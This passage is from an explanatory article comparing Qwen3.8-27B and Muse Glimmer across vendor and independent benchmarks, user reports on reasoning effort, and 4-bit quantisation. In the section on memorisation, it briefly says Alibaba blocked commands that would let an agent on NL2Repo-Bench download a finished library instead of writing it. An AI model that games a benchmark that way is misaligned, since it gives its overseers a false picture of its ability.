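| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 83.7 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 66.0 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | 91.1 | 75.8 | 89.4 | 86.6 |

Qwen's biggest lead over Glimmer is on Terminal-Bench, where the scores correspond to about 65 of the 89 tasks for Qwen and 46 for Glimmer. Its smallest lead is on IFBench, where the difference is about seven of the 294 prompts.

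Alibaba built QwenSWEBench, CoWorkBench and RecreationBench itself. In RecreationBench, a model has to recreate existing applications. Van Weelie (2026), in *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*, points out that QwenSWEBench and CoWorkBench come with a one-line description and no published task list or sample size, so nobody outside the company can check the results. A company can also tune its model to its own tests, even unintentionally. The 30-point gain over Qwen3.6-27B on QwenSWEBench is plausible, since the score on DeepSWE 1.1, which Alibaba doesn't list as its own, rose from 13.3 to 42.2. But Alibaba's own benchmarks don't help in choosing between Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer, because Alibaba gives no Glimmer score on any of them.

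### Meta's results

Meta compared Muse Glimmer with two models of similar size, Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen3.6-27B was a reasonable choice because Qwen3.8-27B wasn't out yet, and Raschka considers the dense Qwen3.6-27B a fairer match for Glimmer than the mixture-of-experts model in the same series. The following scores come from Meta's model card, with Glimmer at its default "high" reasoning effort.

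| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 74.6 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 23.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| WildClawBench (long everyday tasks) | 47.6 | 37.6 | 43.2 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, a rating) | 953 | 811 | 1141 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 65.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.2 | 36.9 | 50.2 |
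| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| IFBench | 77.0 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.7 | 89.2 | 94.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.0 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 80.0 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | 75.8 | 72.5 | 77.8 |

The full card has 22 capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks. Glimmer beats Gemma on 19 of the 22 capability benchmarks but beats Qwen3.6-27B on only 12. It is clearly ahead on MCP Atlas, long documents and following instructions. By Meta's own figures, the older Qwen model was already much better at terminal work and operating a desktop.

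Meta's technical report came out on 26 October, ten weeks after Qwen3.8-27B, but it still compares Glimmer only with Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B and describes Glimmer as setting a new standard for its size.

### Where Alibaba got Glimmer's scores

A footnote in Qwen's card says all models except Opus 4.6 ran SWE-bench Pro in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a 256K-token context window. It also says Alibaba corrected problematic tasks and retested all the other models on the corrected set. If so, Alibaba itself must have tested Glimmer.

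However, Alibaba almost certainly reused published scores for Glimmer. Glimmer's 51.2 is the score Meta got with the original tasks and a simpler harness, which had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. One match could be a coincidence, but all eight Glimmer scores in Alibaba's results match Meta's to the decimal, and repeated runs of a benchmark rarely agree that closely. Meta had taken three of the eight (Terminal-Bench, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam) from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

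van Weelie counts the disclosed harness and settings in favour of Alibaba's comparison. They do help in judging Qwen3.8-27B's own score, but they don't seem to apply to Glimmer's.

The SWE-bench Pro score of 53.5 for Qwen3.6-27B may also be an old number. Alibaba's April launch post for the model gives the same score, measured in an in-house harness with command and file-editing tools and a 200K context window. Either a new run in Claude Code gave an identical result, or Alibaba reused the April score. Other scores also stayed the same between the Qwen3.6-27B model card and the August table, including 87.8 on GPQA Diamond and 24.0 on Humanity's Last Exam. Reusing a score is normal when the test conditions haven't changed, but the footnote for SWE-bench Pro describes different conditions from those in April.

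### The conflict over SWE-bench Pro

The two companies disagree on whether Glimmer or the older Qwen3.6-27B scores higher on SWE-bench Pro. Both report 51.2 for Glimmer, but Meta reports 50.2 for Qwen3.6-27B and Alibaba reports 53.5.

*Muse Glimmer 30B* explains that Meta did not use Alibaba's higher figure for Qwen3.6-27B because Alibaba had measured it on a refined version of the benchmark. Meta instead tested the model on the original tasks. In its comparison, both models did the same tasks in the same harness, and each score is an average of four runs.

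Correcting the tasks could account for the difference by itself. Some coding benchmarks contain tasks that no model can reasonably pass, for example because the hidden tests look for a function name that the description never mentions. Qwen3.6-27B's 50.2% means that it solved about 367 of the 731 tasks. Suppose 45 of the tasks were impossible and Alibaba had removed them:

```
367 / 731        = 50.2%
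367 / (731 − 45) = 53.5%
```

Removing 45 tasks would raise Qwen3.6-27B's score by 3.3 points, to 53.5%, without the model solving anything new. Glimmer's 374 solutions would come to 54.5% on the same reduced set, still a point ahead. Alibaba may have repaired the tasks instead of removing them, in which case Qwen3.6-27B would need to solve 24 more to reach 53.5%. Neither the April post nor the August card gives the number of corrected tasks, so 45 is only an illustration.

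The harness is the other possible cause. It determines which tools the model has, how much of a long error message is passed to the model, and what happens when the context fills up. A model also tends to do better with tools that resemble the ones it used in training. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) reports that an independent researcher ran Qwen3.6-27B in Claude Code and got a score of 90.0 on SWE-bench Verified. Alibaba got 77.2 with its in-house harness. The 90.0 is one researcher's result and surprisingly high, so it doesn't establish how much Claude Code usually raises the score.

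Scores can drop just as sharply. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* reports that Qwen3.6 27B scored 42.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a harness called Pi, while Alibaba reports 59.3% for the same model in one called Terminus 2. The paper tested a 4-bit build in a single run, whereas Alibaba averaged five runs and allowed three hours per task, so the harness may explain only part of the difference. *WildClawBench* isolates the harness's effect better by running the same 60 tasks in four harnesses, but Meta ran it in only one.

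If the 53.5 is the April score, the corrected tasks are the more likely cause, because Alibaba's April harness had much the same tools as Meta's. Glimmer and Qwen3.6-27B are about equally good at SWE-bench Pro. Meta's one-point lead for Glimmer amounts to seven of the 731 tasks, and a score near 50% on that many tasks has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way.

### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6

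Alibaba compares Qwen3.8-27B with Opus 4.6, a large commercial model. Qwen3.8-27B scores higher on SWE-bench Pro, on programming contests and on every image benchmark for which Alibaba gives both scores. It scores lower on Terminal-Bench, NL2Repo-Bench, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The gap is widest on Humanity's Last Exam, where Qwen3.8-27B scores 30.8 and Opus 4.6 scores 40.0, probably because the exam depends on rare specialist knowledge and a smaller model can't store as much of it.

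Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, 61.7 to 53.4, is weaker than it seems. Alibaba states that it used the official score for Opus 4.6 and did not run the model itself, so Opus didn't benefit from the corrected tasks. Alibaba said in its April post that it had tested all the models on the corrected tasks, and *How to Use Qwen3.6-27B*, which reproduces those results, lists a score of 57.1 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 should do at least as well under the same conditions, which would cut Qwen3.8-27B's lead from 8.3 points to 4.6 or less.

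By August, Opus 4.6 was also an old model to compare against. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 64.3 on SWE-bench Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. By the time of Alibaba's launch, *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* had already compared the larger Qwen model with Opus 4.8.

The same caution applies to images, where Alibaba reports some of its widest margins over Opus. Opus 4.6 was known to be weak at processing images. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Opus 4.7* says the new version accepts images with more than three times as many pixels. It also quotes the security company XBOW, whose visual acuity test scored Opus 4.6 at 54.5% and Opus 4.7 at 98.5%.

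### How far ahead Qwen3.8-27B is

Neither company has published a test of Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer under the same conditions. But both published scores for Qwen3.6-27B, and the difference between its two scores on a test gives a rough idea of how much the conditions matter. If Qwen3.6-27B scored three points higher on Alibaba's version of a test than on Meta's, Glimmer might have scored three points higher on Alibaba's version too. The last column below adjusts Glimmer's scores by this difference. It omits CharXiv because Meta used Alibaba's score for Qwen3.6-27B on that test.

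| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B in Meta's results | Qwen3.6-27B in Alibaba's results | Qwen3.8-27B's published lead over Glimmer | Lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 50.2 | 53.5 | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60.7 | 63.4 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 75.6 | 63.9 | 18.4 | 30.1 |
| IFBench | 70.8 | 69.1 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 87.8 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.1 | 24.0 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
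| OmniDocBench 1.5 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 |

The mismatch is worst on OmniDocBench. Meta changed the scoring to grade mathematical formulas as ordinary text instead of separately, and to use a simpler way of matching the model's output to the correct answer. Qwen3.6-27B scored 11.6 points lower under Meta's scoring than in Alibaba's results. Alibaba then listed Glimmer's score from Meta's version beside Qwen scores from its own version, so most of Qwen's 15-point lead probably comes from the difference in scoring.

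On OSWorld-Verified, the adjustment goes the other way and implies that Qwen3.8-27B would score 96 in Meta's set-up, which is hard to believe. Meta allowed up to 200 steps per task and kept the last 19 screenshots in view, while Alibaba's card describes no conditions for this test. Qwen3.8-27B is still clearly ahead of Glimmer, because even the older Qwen model beat Glimmer by almost ten points when Meta ran both.

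Terminal-Bench is the best evidence that Qwen3.8-27B is ahead. Both companies' figures come from the Terminus harness, and their scores for Qwen3.6-27B are close. Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Muse Glimmer is far larger than the difference between those two scores. Its adjusted lead on GPQA Diamond is only about four questions.

Reasoning effort also affects the comparison. Glimmer's published scores use its second-highest level, whereas Qwen3.8-27B's default is its highest. *Muse Glimmer 30B* also includes results at the top level, where Glimmer gains 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench, 3.8 on OSWorld-Verified and 2.1 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond gain would cancel Qwen's adjusted lead, but the other two are too small to change the order. Between the lowest and highest levels, Glimmer's score rises from 36.2 to 66.8 on LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests contest programming, but only from 50.5 to 51.6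 on SWE-bench Pro. A home user could therefore avoid a lot of waiting by lowering the effort for routine code repairs.

The published scores don't show which model is better at tool use and long documents. Glimmer beat Qwen3.6-27B on 12 benchmarks in Meta's results, but Alibaba's table includes only three of them and omits MCP Atlas, DeepSearchQA and AA-LCR. Qwen3.8-27B may well have caught up on the missing benchmarks, given how much it improved elsewhere, but Alibaba hasn't published those scores. An MCP Atlas score from Alibaba would also be comparable with Meta's only if both were graded the same way. Anthropic had to update Opus 4.6's score on that benchmark after Scale AI revised the grading method.

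Models can also score well on public benchmarks partly from memory, because the tasks may be in their training data. Anthropic found signs that its models had memorised some SWE-bench tasks, although Opus 4.7's improvement over Opus 4.6 remained when those tasks were excluded. Meta says it screened all its benchmarks for this problem. Alibaba mentions no such check in Qwen's model card, but says it guarded against another kind of cheating on NL2Repo-Bench by blocking commands that would have let the agent download the finished library instead of writing it.

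Alibaba also tested the model under conditions that most home computers can't match. Its coding tests used a 256K context window, about three times what fits alongside the 4-bit build on a 24 GB card, and QwenSWEBench allowed up to eight hours per task. An agent on a home computer may run out of context partway through a long repair that the same model completed in Alibaba's tests.

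## Independent tests and users' reports

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm from which Meta took some of Glimmer's published scores, has run both models through the same benchmarks. Qwen3.8-27B scored clearly higher, by a wider margin than in the companies' own figures. But at its default setting it generated more than three times as many tokens as Glimmer, which means a longer wait on a home computer. The choice between them therefore depends a good deal on how well Qwen does when it reasons less.

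### The same tests for both models

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks into a single score. In August they covered office work, customer service, terminal work, scientific coding, exam questions, research-level physics, factual recall and long documents. The firm's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives Glimmer 35 points at its default effort, just behind Qwen3.6-27B at 38 and ahead of Gemma 4 31B at 30. Meta had given the firm access before the launch, but the write-up openly describes Glimmer's weaknesses. A week later, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 at its default effort, according to the firm's *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B*.

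The firm's page for Qwen3.8-27B also lists results on single benchmarks, several of which it has run on Glimmer too:

| Test | Qwen3.8-27B, extra high effort | Muse Glimmer, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.8% | 52% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 33.9% | 22.0% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 48.0% | 24% |
| MMMU-Pro (reasoning about images) | 76% | 74% |
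| GDPval-AA (professional work, a rating) | 1427 | 953 |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 29% | 82% |

The last two rows compare slightly different versions of the tests, so only a large gap means much there.

When one firm tested both models, Qwen led Muse Glimmer by about 28 points on Terminal-Bench, 12 on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 on GPQA Diamond. All three leads are larger than in the companies' adjusted figures. Qwen solved roughly 71 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, about six more than in Alibaba's own test.

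Glimmer's advantage over the older Qwen model was in tool use. In August, Artificial Analysis called Glimmer's score on τ³-Banking, which tests how a model handles requests from simulated bank customers, among the best for its class. Qwen3.8-27B scores twice as high. This one benchmark doesn't replace the missing MCP Atlas score, but it makes it hard to argue that Glimmer is still ahead in tool use. The two models are about level on long documents. Qwen3.8-27B scores 82.0% on Artificial Analysis's AA-LCR test, and Meta reports 80.0% for Glimmer.

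GDPval-AA rates models by comparing their work on realistic professional tasks, with human work set at 1,000 points. Glimmer scores below 1,000 and Qwen well above it. On the usual scale for such ratings, their 474-point gap would mean that Qwen's work wins about 94% of direct comparisons with Glimmer's, though the change of version makes that figure approximate.

The hallucination rate may matter more to someone who wants a general assistant. AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. The rate is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Out of 100 questions, Qwen3.8-27B gets about 17 right, as one would expect from a model of its size, gets 24 wrong, and declines the other 59 or so, which makes its rate about 29%. Glimmer's rate is 82%. An agent that recognizes it lacks an answer can search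 the web, whereas Glimmer is more likely to continue with something it has made up.

All of these scores are for models running on servers, not for the 4-bit builds that home users usually download.

#### A harder index

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5, which mostly uses private datasets, making it harder for models to score well from memory. Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 on the new index and Glimmer 6, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*. The median for open models of similar size is 11 or 12. Qwen's lead has not shrunk a lot since August, which suggests that it did not come mainly from memorised answers.

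Qwen3.8-27B completes almost 80% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 5.6% in version 4.1 and 0.5% in a new variant with scientific research tasks. Both of these scores are lower because the tests are harder. Neither model is close to doing the hardest terminal work by itself.

The old score of 52 had attracted attention because much larger models scored about the same. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called the 27B "truly astonishing" and noted that it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point behind two open Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Programmers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about the score in anana_'s *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis*. One took it as proof that the index is flawed, because they thought the model was nowhere near the others in that range. Another,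 who had tested the model on a private three-step programming task, thought the score was deserved.

Both could be right, because models with equal averages can have different strengths. anana_ pointed out that Qwen3.8-27B was slightly less accurate than its predecessor on the factual questions, although its overall score rose by 14 points, and suggested that Alibaba had traded knowledge for other abilities. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that the index may not apply directly to every use. The index is still the best evidence available for choosing between two models of the same size.

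#### Images

Roboflow's *Muse Glimmer 30B vs Qwen3.8 27B* (2026) compares the models on images. Roboflow, which sells computer vision software, updated these results on 12 November.

| Task | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects and marking their position | 41.0 | 65.7 |
| Reasoning about images | 57.6 | 62.0 |
| Identifying what is shown | 81.3 | 85.4 |
| Counting | 66.2 | 64.9 |

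Three of the four gaps are small, and Glimmer is slightly ahead on counting. Glimmer is further behind on marking positions. An agent operating a desktop has to know exactly where a button is to click on it, so this weakness may partly explain Glimmer's low score on OSWorld-Verified in the companies' tables.

#### What 16 problems can show

On 15 August, the day after Qwen's release, KGPTalkie compared Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on one RTX 5090, using 16 problems whose answers a program could check. Running the models on a single card is much closer to home use than testing them on rented servers, and automatic checking means the tester's taste doesn't affect the result. But 16 problems are too few to rank models of similar ability.

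If a model solves 12 of the 16 problems, its true success rate on problems of that kind could be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. Comparing models on the same problems helps a little, because only the problems on which they differ count. But if two equally good models differ on five problems, one of them will still solve all five one time in 16. One model would have to solve six problems that the other misses, with none the other way, before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. A test of this size can expose a model that fails badly or a set-up that doesn't work, and it can measure speed well.

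### Simon Willison's trial

Willison tried Qwen3.8-27B two days after its release, on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip and 128 GB of memory and on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI. He used a 17 GB, 4-bit build in LM Studio, an application for running local models, and began with the default effort level, "xhigh" (extra high).

Willison's first attempts failed because LM Studio limited Qwen to 8,192 tokens of context by default, and the model used them all reasoning about simple requests. He reloaded it with the full window of 262,144 tokens.

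Willison then gave it his test for every new model, drawing a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format written as code. Qwen used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the drawing, and took 21 minutes in total. The bicycle frame had the right shape, there was a leg on each side, and the wings reached the handlebars. Willison considered it by far the best pelican he had got from a model on his own machine, but said it was "absolutely not" worth the wait.

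With reasoning turned off, the same prompt took 137 seconds and 3,715 tokens. The frame was now wrong, the feet missed the pedals and the bird wasn't holding on to anything. The code for the two drawings was about the same length, so the model spent nearly all of the extra 19 minutes reasoning.

Willison then tried a much simpler prompt, "draw an svg of a circle". Qwen's reasoning output described the request as simple, but went on to propose "a carefully crafted piece" and compare colour schemes and background styles. Several minutes later, the model produced an animated circle. Willison hadn't asked for animation, but he found the result beautiful.

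Willison gave Qwen a photograph of two pelicans on a rock with three smaller birds and asked for bounding boxes, the coordinates of a rectangle around each pelican. Both rectangles fitted closely. This is only one photograph, but the result agrees with Roboflow's figures. Willison also had the model write a web page that draws such boxes on any picture. At extra high effort, the page worked, and Qwen added a demonstration scene with pelicans. With reasoning off, the page looked fine but put the boxes in the wrong place.

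Qwen also ran a coding agent. Willison chose Pi because its built-in instructions are short, which suits smaller models. He asked Qwen the same question about Datasette's source code that he had asked Glimmer, and called the answer very solid. Qwen then wrote and tested a script to convert the record of that session into a readable document, and the script did what he needed.

He advised ignoring the default and starting with low effort or none. The trial is good evidence that the default can be impractical on this kind of hardware, but weak evidence about quality, because it includes only one drawing at each setting tested and the model's output varies from run to run. It also leaves out the settings in between, which most people would want to use.

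### Accuracy at lower effort

Artificial Analysis has tested Qwen3.8-27B at all its levels. The table combines the August index with version 5, and the tokens, times and costs are for version 5. Qwen's costs come from a separate Artificial Analysis page.

| Model and effort | August index | Index version 5 | Tokens written | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, extra high | 52 | 20 | 128 million | 27.9 | $3.53 |
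| Qwen3.8-27B, medium | 44 | 18 | 89.3 million | 23.1 | $2.51 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low | 43 | 16 | 77.3 million | 19.3 | $1.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 35 | 10 | 37.5 million | 15.0 | $4.63 |
| Muse Glimmer, high | 35 | 6 | 39.5 million | 4.8 | $0.21 |

Low effort uses 40% fewer tokens than extra high. It scores nine points lower on the August index and four points lower on the newer one, keeping about four fifths of the extra-high score on each. Medium effort scores one or two points higher than low on both indexes and uses about 16% more tokens.

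The August scores also show that most of Qwen's progress since April depends on long reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B is 14 points ahead of Qwen3.6-27B at extra high effort but only five ahead at low. Someone who upgrades from the older model but uses low effort to get faster answers loses almost two thirds of the improvement.

At low reasoning effort, Qwen still leads Glimmer by eight points on the August index and ten on version 5, but it writes about twice as many tokens. With reasoning off, Qwen writes slightly fewer tokens than Glimmer, yet matches it on the August index and beats it on version 5. Long reasoning therefore explains much of the gap between the two models, but not all of it.

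The times in the table don't reliably predict how long a user would wait at home, because they come from hosted services, and different companies host the two models at different speeds. The token counts are more useful, because the two models have almost the same limit on decode speed on a home computer. The counts suggest that Qwen would take very roughly twice as long as Glimmer at low effort and three times as long at extra high, before any gain from speculative decoding.

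Changing the effort setting makes a more noticeable difference on a single question. On Alibaba's service, Qwen starts its answer after 84 seconds at extra high effort and after 14 seconds at low effort. Glimmer starts after about 15 seconds on the services that host it.

With reasoning off, Qwen writes the fewest tokens but costs the most per task. The August tests show something similar, with low effort the cheapest setting at $0.26 per task. This is probably because agents read far more than they write. In the version 5 tests at extra high effort, Qwen3.8-27B read 9.87 billion tokens, 77 for each one it wrote, because an agent sends the model the whole history again at every step. A model that doesn't reason probably makes more mistakes and needs more steps to finish, and each extra step means paying for the history again. Home users don't pay per token, and the engine's cache avoids most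 of the rereading. But the extra steps still take time, so turning reasoning off makes more sense for single questions than for agents.

Two smaller tests also covered this setting. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), published on a browser company's site, summarises one by John T Davies, who ran 4-bit builds on an M5 Max and a DGX Spark and averaged two runs. Davies also found that results improved markedly from no reasoning to low effort. At extra high effort, the model sometimes passed 50,000 reasoning tokens without finishing. With a limit of 64,000, some of those tasks finished, some after about an hour, and still got full marks. The tasks aren't public and Tabbit could not recheck the original post, so the test shows that such runs happen but not how often.

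The other test, a video by the YouTube channel Luke's Dev Lab, produced results that partly differ from Artificial Analysis's. According to a summary in a discussion on Qwen's Hugging Face page, medium reasoning effort used the fewest tokens overall, and low effort used the most on complicated tasks. If there were only a few runs, a single one in which the model took a wrong approach could easily produce this result. Another possible explanation is that too little planning at the start leads to more work later. Artificial Analysis's averages are a more reliable guide to what usually happens, and they show low effort using the fewest tokens of the three levels.

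### Complaints that the setting does nothing

Many home users reported that they couldn't get Qwen to reason less. A user called kremerneil started the same Hugging Face discussion by writing that the model spent all of its context on reasoning, even for simple tasks, and then failed. It also compared the user's file with others that nobody had mentioned, and setting the effort to medium or low made no difference. In another discussion on Qwen's page, a user with an RTX 5090 described asking for a simple bug fix at low effort. The model found the bug within a minute or two, then spent more than half an hour reading unrelated files until the user stopped it. This user had been working with a version of Qwen3.6-27B tuned to reason less, which would have made the difference more noticeable.

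The complaint about context is credible. Willison's pelican request used about 25,500 tokens, including the reasoning. Because Qwen keeps its earlier reasoning by default, three such requests would nearly fill the context that fits on a 24 GB card.

The effort setting changes the instruction that the chat template adds to the prompt, but doesn't limit the number of reasoning tokens. At extra high effort, as a participant in anana_'s thread explained, the instruction tells the model to "validate key assumptions, consider plausible alternatives" and put correctness first. At low effort, it asks for brief, focused thinking. At medium, the template adds no instruction, which a proposed correction to Qwen's template also confirms. The same participant had seen the model reason for longer at medium than at extra high. Another replied that Alibaba had trained the model on these instructions, so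 they should have more effect than an ordinary request in a prompt.

The figures from Artificial Analysis support the second view. On Alibaba's service, the setting clearly works on average, with the model using 128, 89 and 77 million tokens at the three levels. But single tasks can still use far more tokens than the average, and users naturally post about those.

The software between the user and the model can also cause problems. The hosting service Doubleword says on its Qwen3.8-27B page that the effort levels turn reasoning on but don't adjust the amount. Claude Code sends the level "high" by default, which Qwen's template doesn't recognise, so every request fails with an error when the two are connected through vLLM. One proposed fix treats "high" as extra high, which removes the error but leaves the user at the slowest setting. Another, edwardyoon79's *Update chat_template.jinja*, added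 an explicit entry for medium, and a user replied that "high" was still missing. Titles in Qwen's discussion list show that users were still asking for an official Claude Code fix weeks after the release.

Compression may also lengthen the reasoning. The programmer with the three-step task found that a 4-bit build produced two to three times as much reasoning as an 8-bit one and needed more turns, though the final quality was similar.

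The workaround users recommended most is a replacement template by froggeric, a user who had already published one for the previous Qwen model. Someone who tried it reported that Qwen used fewer tokens but was still wordier than Qwen3.6-27B and still strayed from the files it was given. Another workaround is llama.cpp's `--reasoning-budget` option, which cuts off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. Unlike the effort setting, this is a hard limit, but it can stop the model before it has worked through the whole request.

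Some users liked the long reasoning. One wrote that it is worthwhile when the model has the full 256K context, because it eventually stops and then does an excellent job. On Hacker News, a user with a professional Nvidia card described turns of more than an hour on a problem that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't been able to solve. Qwen didn't stop to answer questions and never settled on a solution, but the user was still impressed and preferred it to Anthropic's Sonnet 5. These reports don't really contradict the complaints, which often came from people who wanted a small job done quickly. The users who liked the default tended to have a lot of memory and hard problems.

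### What users say about Glimmer

Reports on Glimmer are fewer, and mostly compare it with Qwen. Willison gave it the same request for a page that draws bounding boxes. Glimmer reasoned for 1,021 tokens at its default setting, while Qwen had used 17,576 at extra high effort. Glimmer's page was plain but worked, except that one unnecessary line of code stopped it from loading pictures from some other websites, which Qwen's page could load. For a small tool like this, many people would rather get Glimmer's version quickly and fix the fault with a second request.

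Commenters in anana_'s thread were divided in the same way. One user found Glimmer more usable than Qwen3.8-27B on their hardware because it answered sooner. Another tried Glimmer as a replacement for Qwen3.6-27B, found its code noticeably worse, then switched to Qwen3.8-27B and was pleased. On Qwen's page, a user who disliked Qwen3.8-27B for anything except code praised Glimmer for prose, finance and communication but called it bad at coding.

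Outside tests support most of this. Glimmer uses far fewer tokens, and it is behind both Qwen models on Terminal-Bench. The praise for its work in finance fits less well with its GDPval-AA score, which is below those of both Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. However, that benchmark tests whole professional assignments carried out by an agent, and someone who mainly wants a clear paragraph about a balance sheet may reasonably prefer the model with the better style.

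## What is lost when the model is compressed to four bits

Alibaba, Meta and Artificial Analysis published scores for the full-precision models, but most home users run a 4-bit build. On short tasks, 4-bit builds score almost the same as the originals. On coding tasks that take an agent most of an hour, one 4-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B solved about 10% fewer than the original. That loss matters, but it is much smaller than Qwen's lead over Muse Glimmer in coding.

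### How a weight fits into four bits

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a quantised file stores each weight as a small whole number. A block of neighbouring weights shares a scale that turns those numbers back into weights. In Q4_0, a simple 4-bit format, each block has 32 weights, and each weight is the stored number times the block's scale, according to Unsloth.

If the largest of four weights from such a block is 0.70, a scale of 0.10 works well because the stored numbers run from −8 to 7.

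| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

If the first weight were 2.80, the scale would have to be 0.40. Both 0.12 and 0.04 would then become zero, and −0.33 would become −0.40. One unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for the whole block, so formats use small blocks. Smaller blocks require more scales, and storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

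Whoever builds the file can also give some layers more bits than others. To find out which layers need them, builders often measure KL divergence, which compares the compressed model's probabilities for the next token with the original's. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the compressed model gives them 85% and 15%, the divergence is 0.011. Meta minimised the same quantity when it trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark.

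AtomicChat's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* describes ten versions of a 4-bit file that differed only in where the extra bits went. In two 17.8 GB files, the divergence was 0.0119 when the extra bits were spread over one type of weight in every layer, and 0.0098 when they were concentrated in the first four and last twelve layers. Another builder's automatic search also selected the last layers. kelnei's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* keeps the feed-forward weights of the last eight layers at eight bits, because some inputs there are ten to twenty times as large as in the middle layers and magnify any rounding error. The table that converts tokens into numbers tolerates heavy compression, since an error there affects only one token's entry.

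### Formats and memory

Q4_K_M is the usual 4-bit choice for llama.cpp. It groups weights into superblocks of 256, mixes precisions, and runs on almost any hardware. Q4_K_M files of the same model can differ in size and accuracy. AtomicChat compared three publishers' files for Qwen3.8-27B and found that they ranged from 16.8 to 19.0 GB, with divergences from 0.011 to 0.021, and that the largest was not the most accurate.

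NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, stores each weight as a floating-point number with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. The available values are closer together near zero, where most weights are. Each group of 16 weights has its own scale. According to Unsloth, the format needs a recent Nvidia chip, such as the RTX 50 series or the DGX Spark. Builds for this model are larger than they would be if every weight were stored in four bits, because their makers keep the attention layers and other sensitive parts at eight or 16 bits. The build by kelnei takes 21.8 GB, which leaves only about 2 GB of a 24 GB card for the context.

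NVFP4 builds often round the data flowing through the model as well as the weights, so the chip can do its arithmetic in four bits. In kelnei's measurements, rounding the data too roughly doubled the divergence, from 0.013 to 0.026.

FP8 uses eight bits per weight, also in floating point. It loses very little, but it needs more than 24 GB and is mainly a format for servers and large workstation cards.

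The next table lists Unsloth's memory requirements alongside AtomicChat's measurements of its own files. The last column shows how often the compressed model and the original assign the highest probability to the same next token.

| Bits per weight | Total memory needed | AtomicChat's file | KL divergence | Same favourite token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56 GB | – | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 31 GB | 28.9 GB | 0.0006 | 98.9% |
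| 6 | 23–26 GB | 25.0 GB | 0.0011 | 98.7% |
| 4 | 16–19 GB | 17.1 GB | 0.011 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 12–14 GB | 13.8 GB | 0.032 | 92.4% |
| 2 | 9–11 GB | 9.9 GB | 0.16 | 83.5% |
| 1 | 7–8 GB | 8.5 GB | 0.34 | 76.3% |

The damage from compression grows slowly down to four bits and quickly below that. AtomicChat underestimates how much context fits beside each file because it assumes 256 KB of cache per token, four times the real figure.

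### Why the two kinds of measurement disagree

KL divergence takes little compute to measure and detects very small changes. Benchmark accuracy is noisy and slow to measure, but it measures what users care about.

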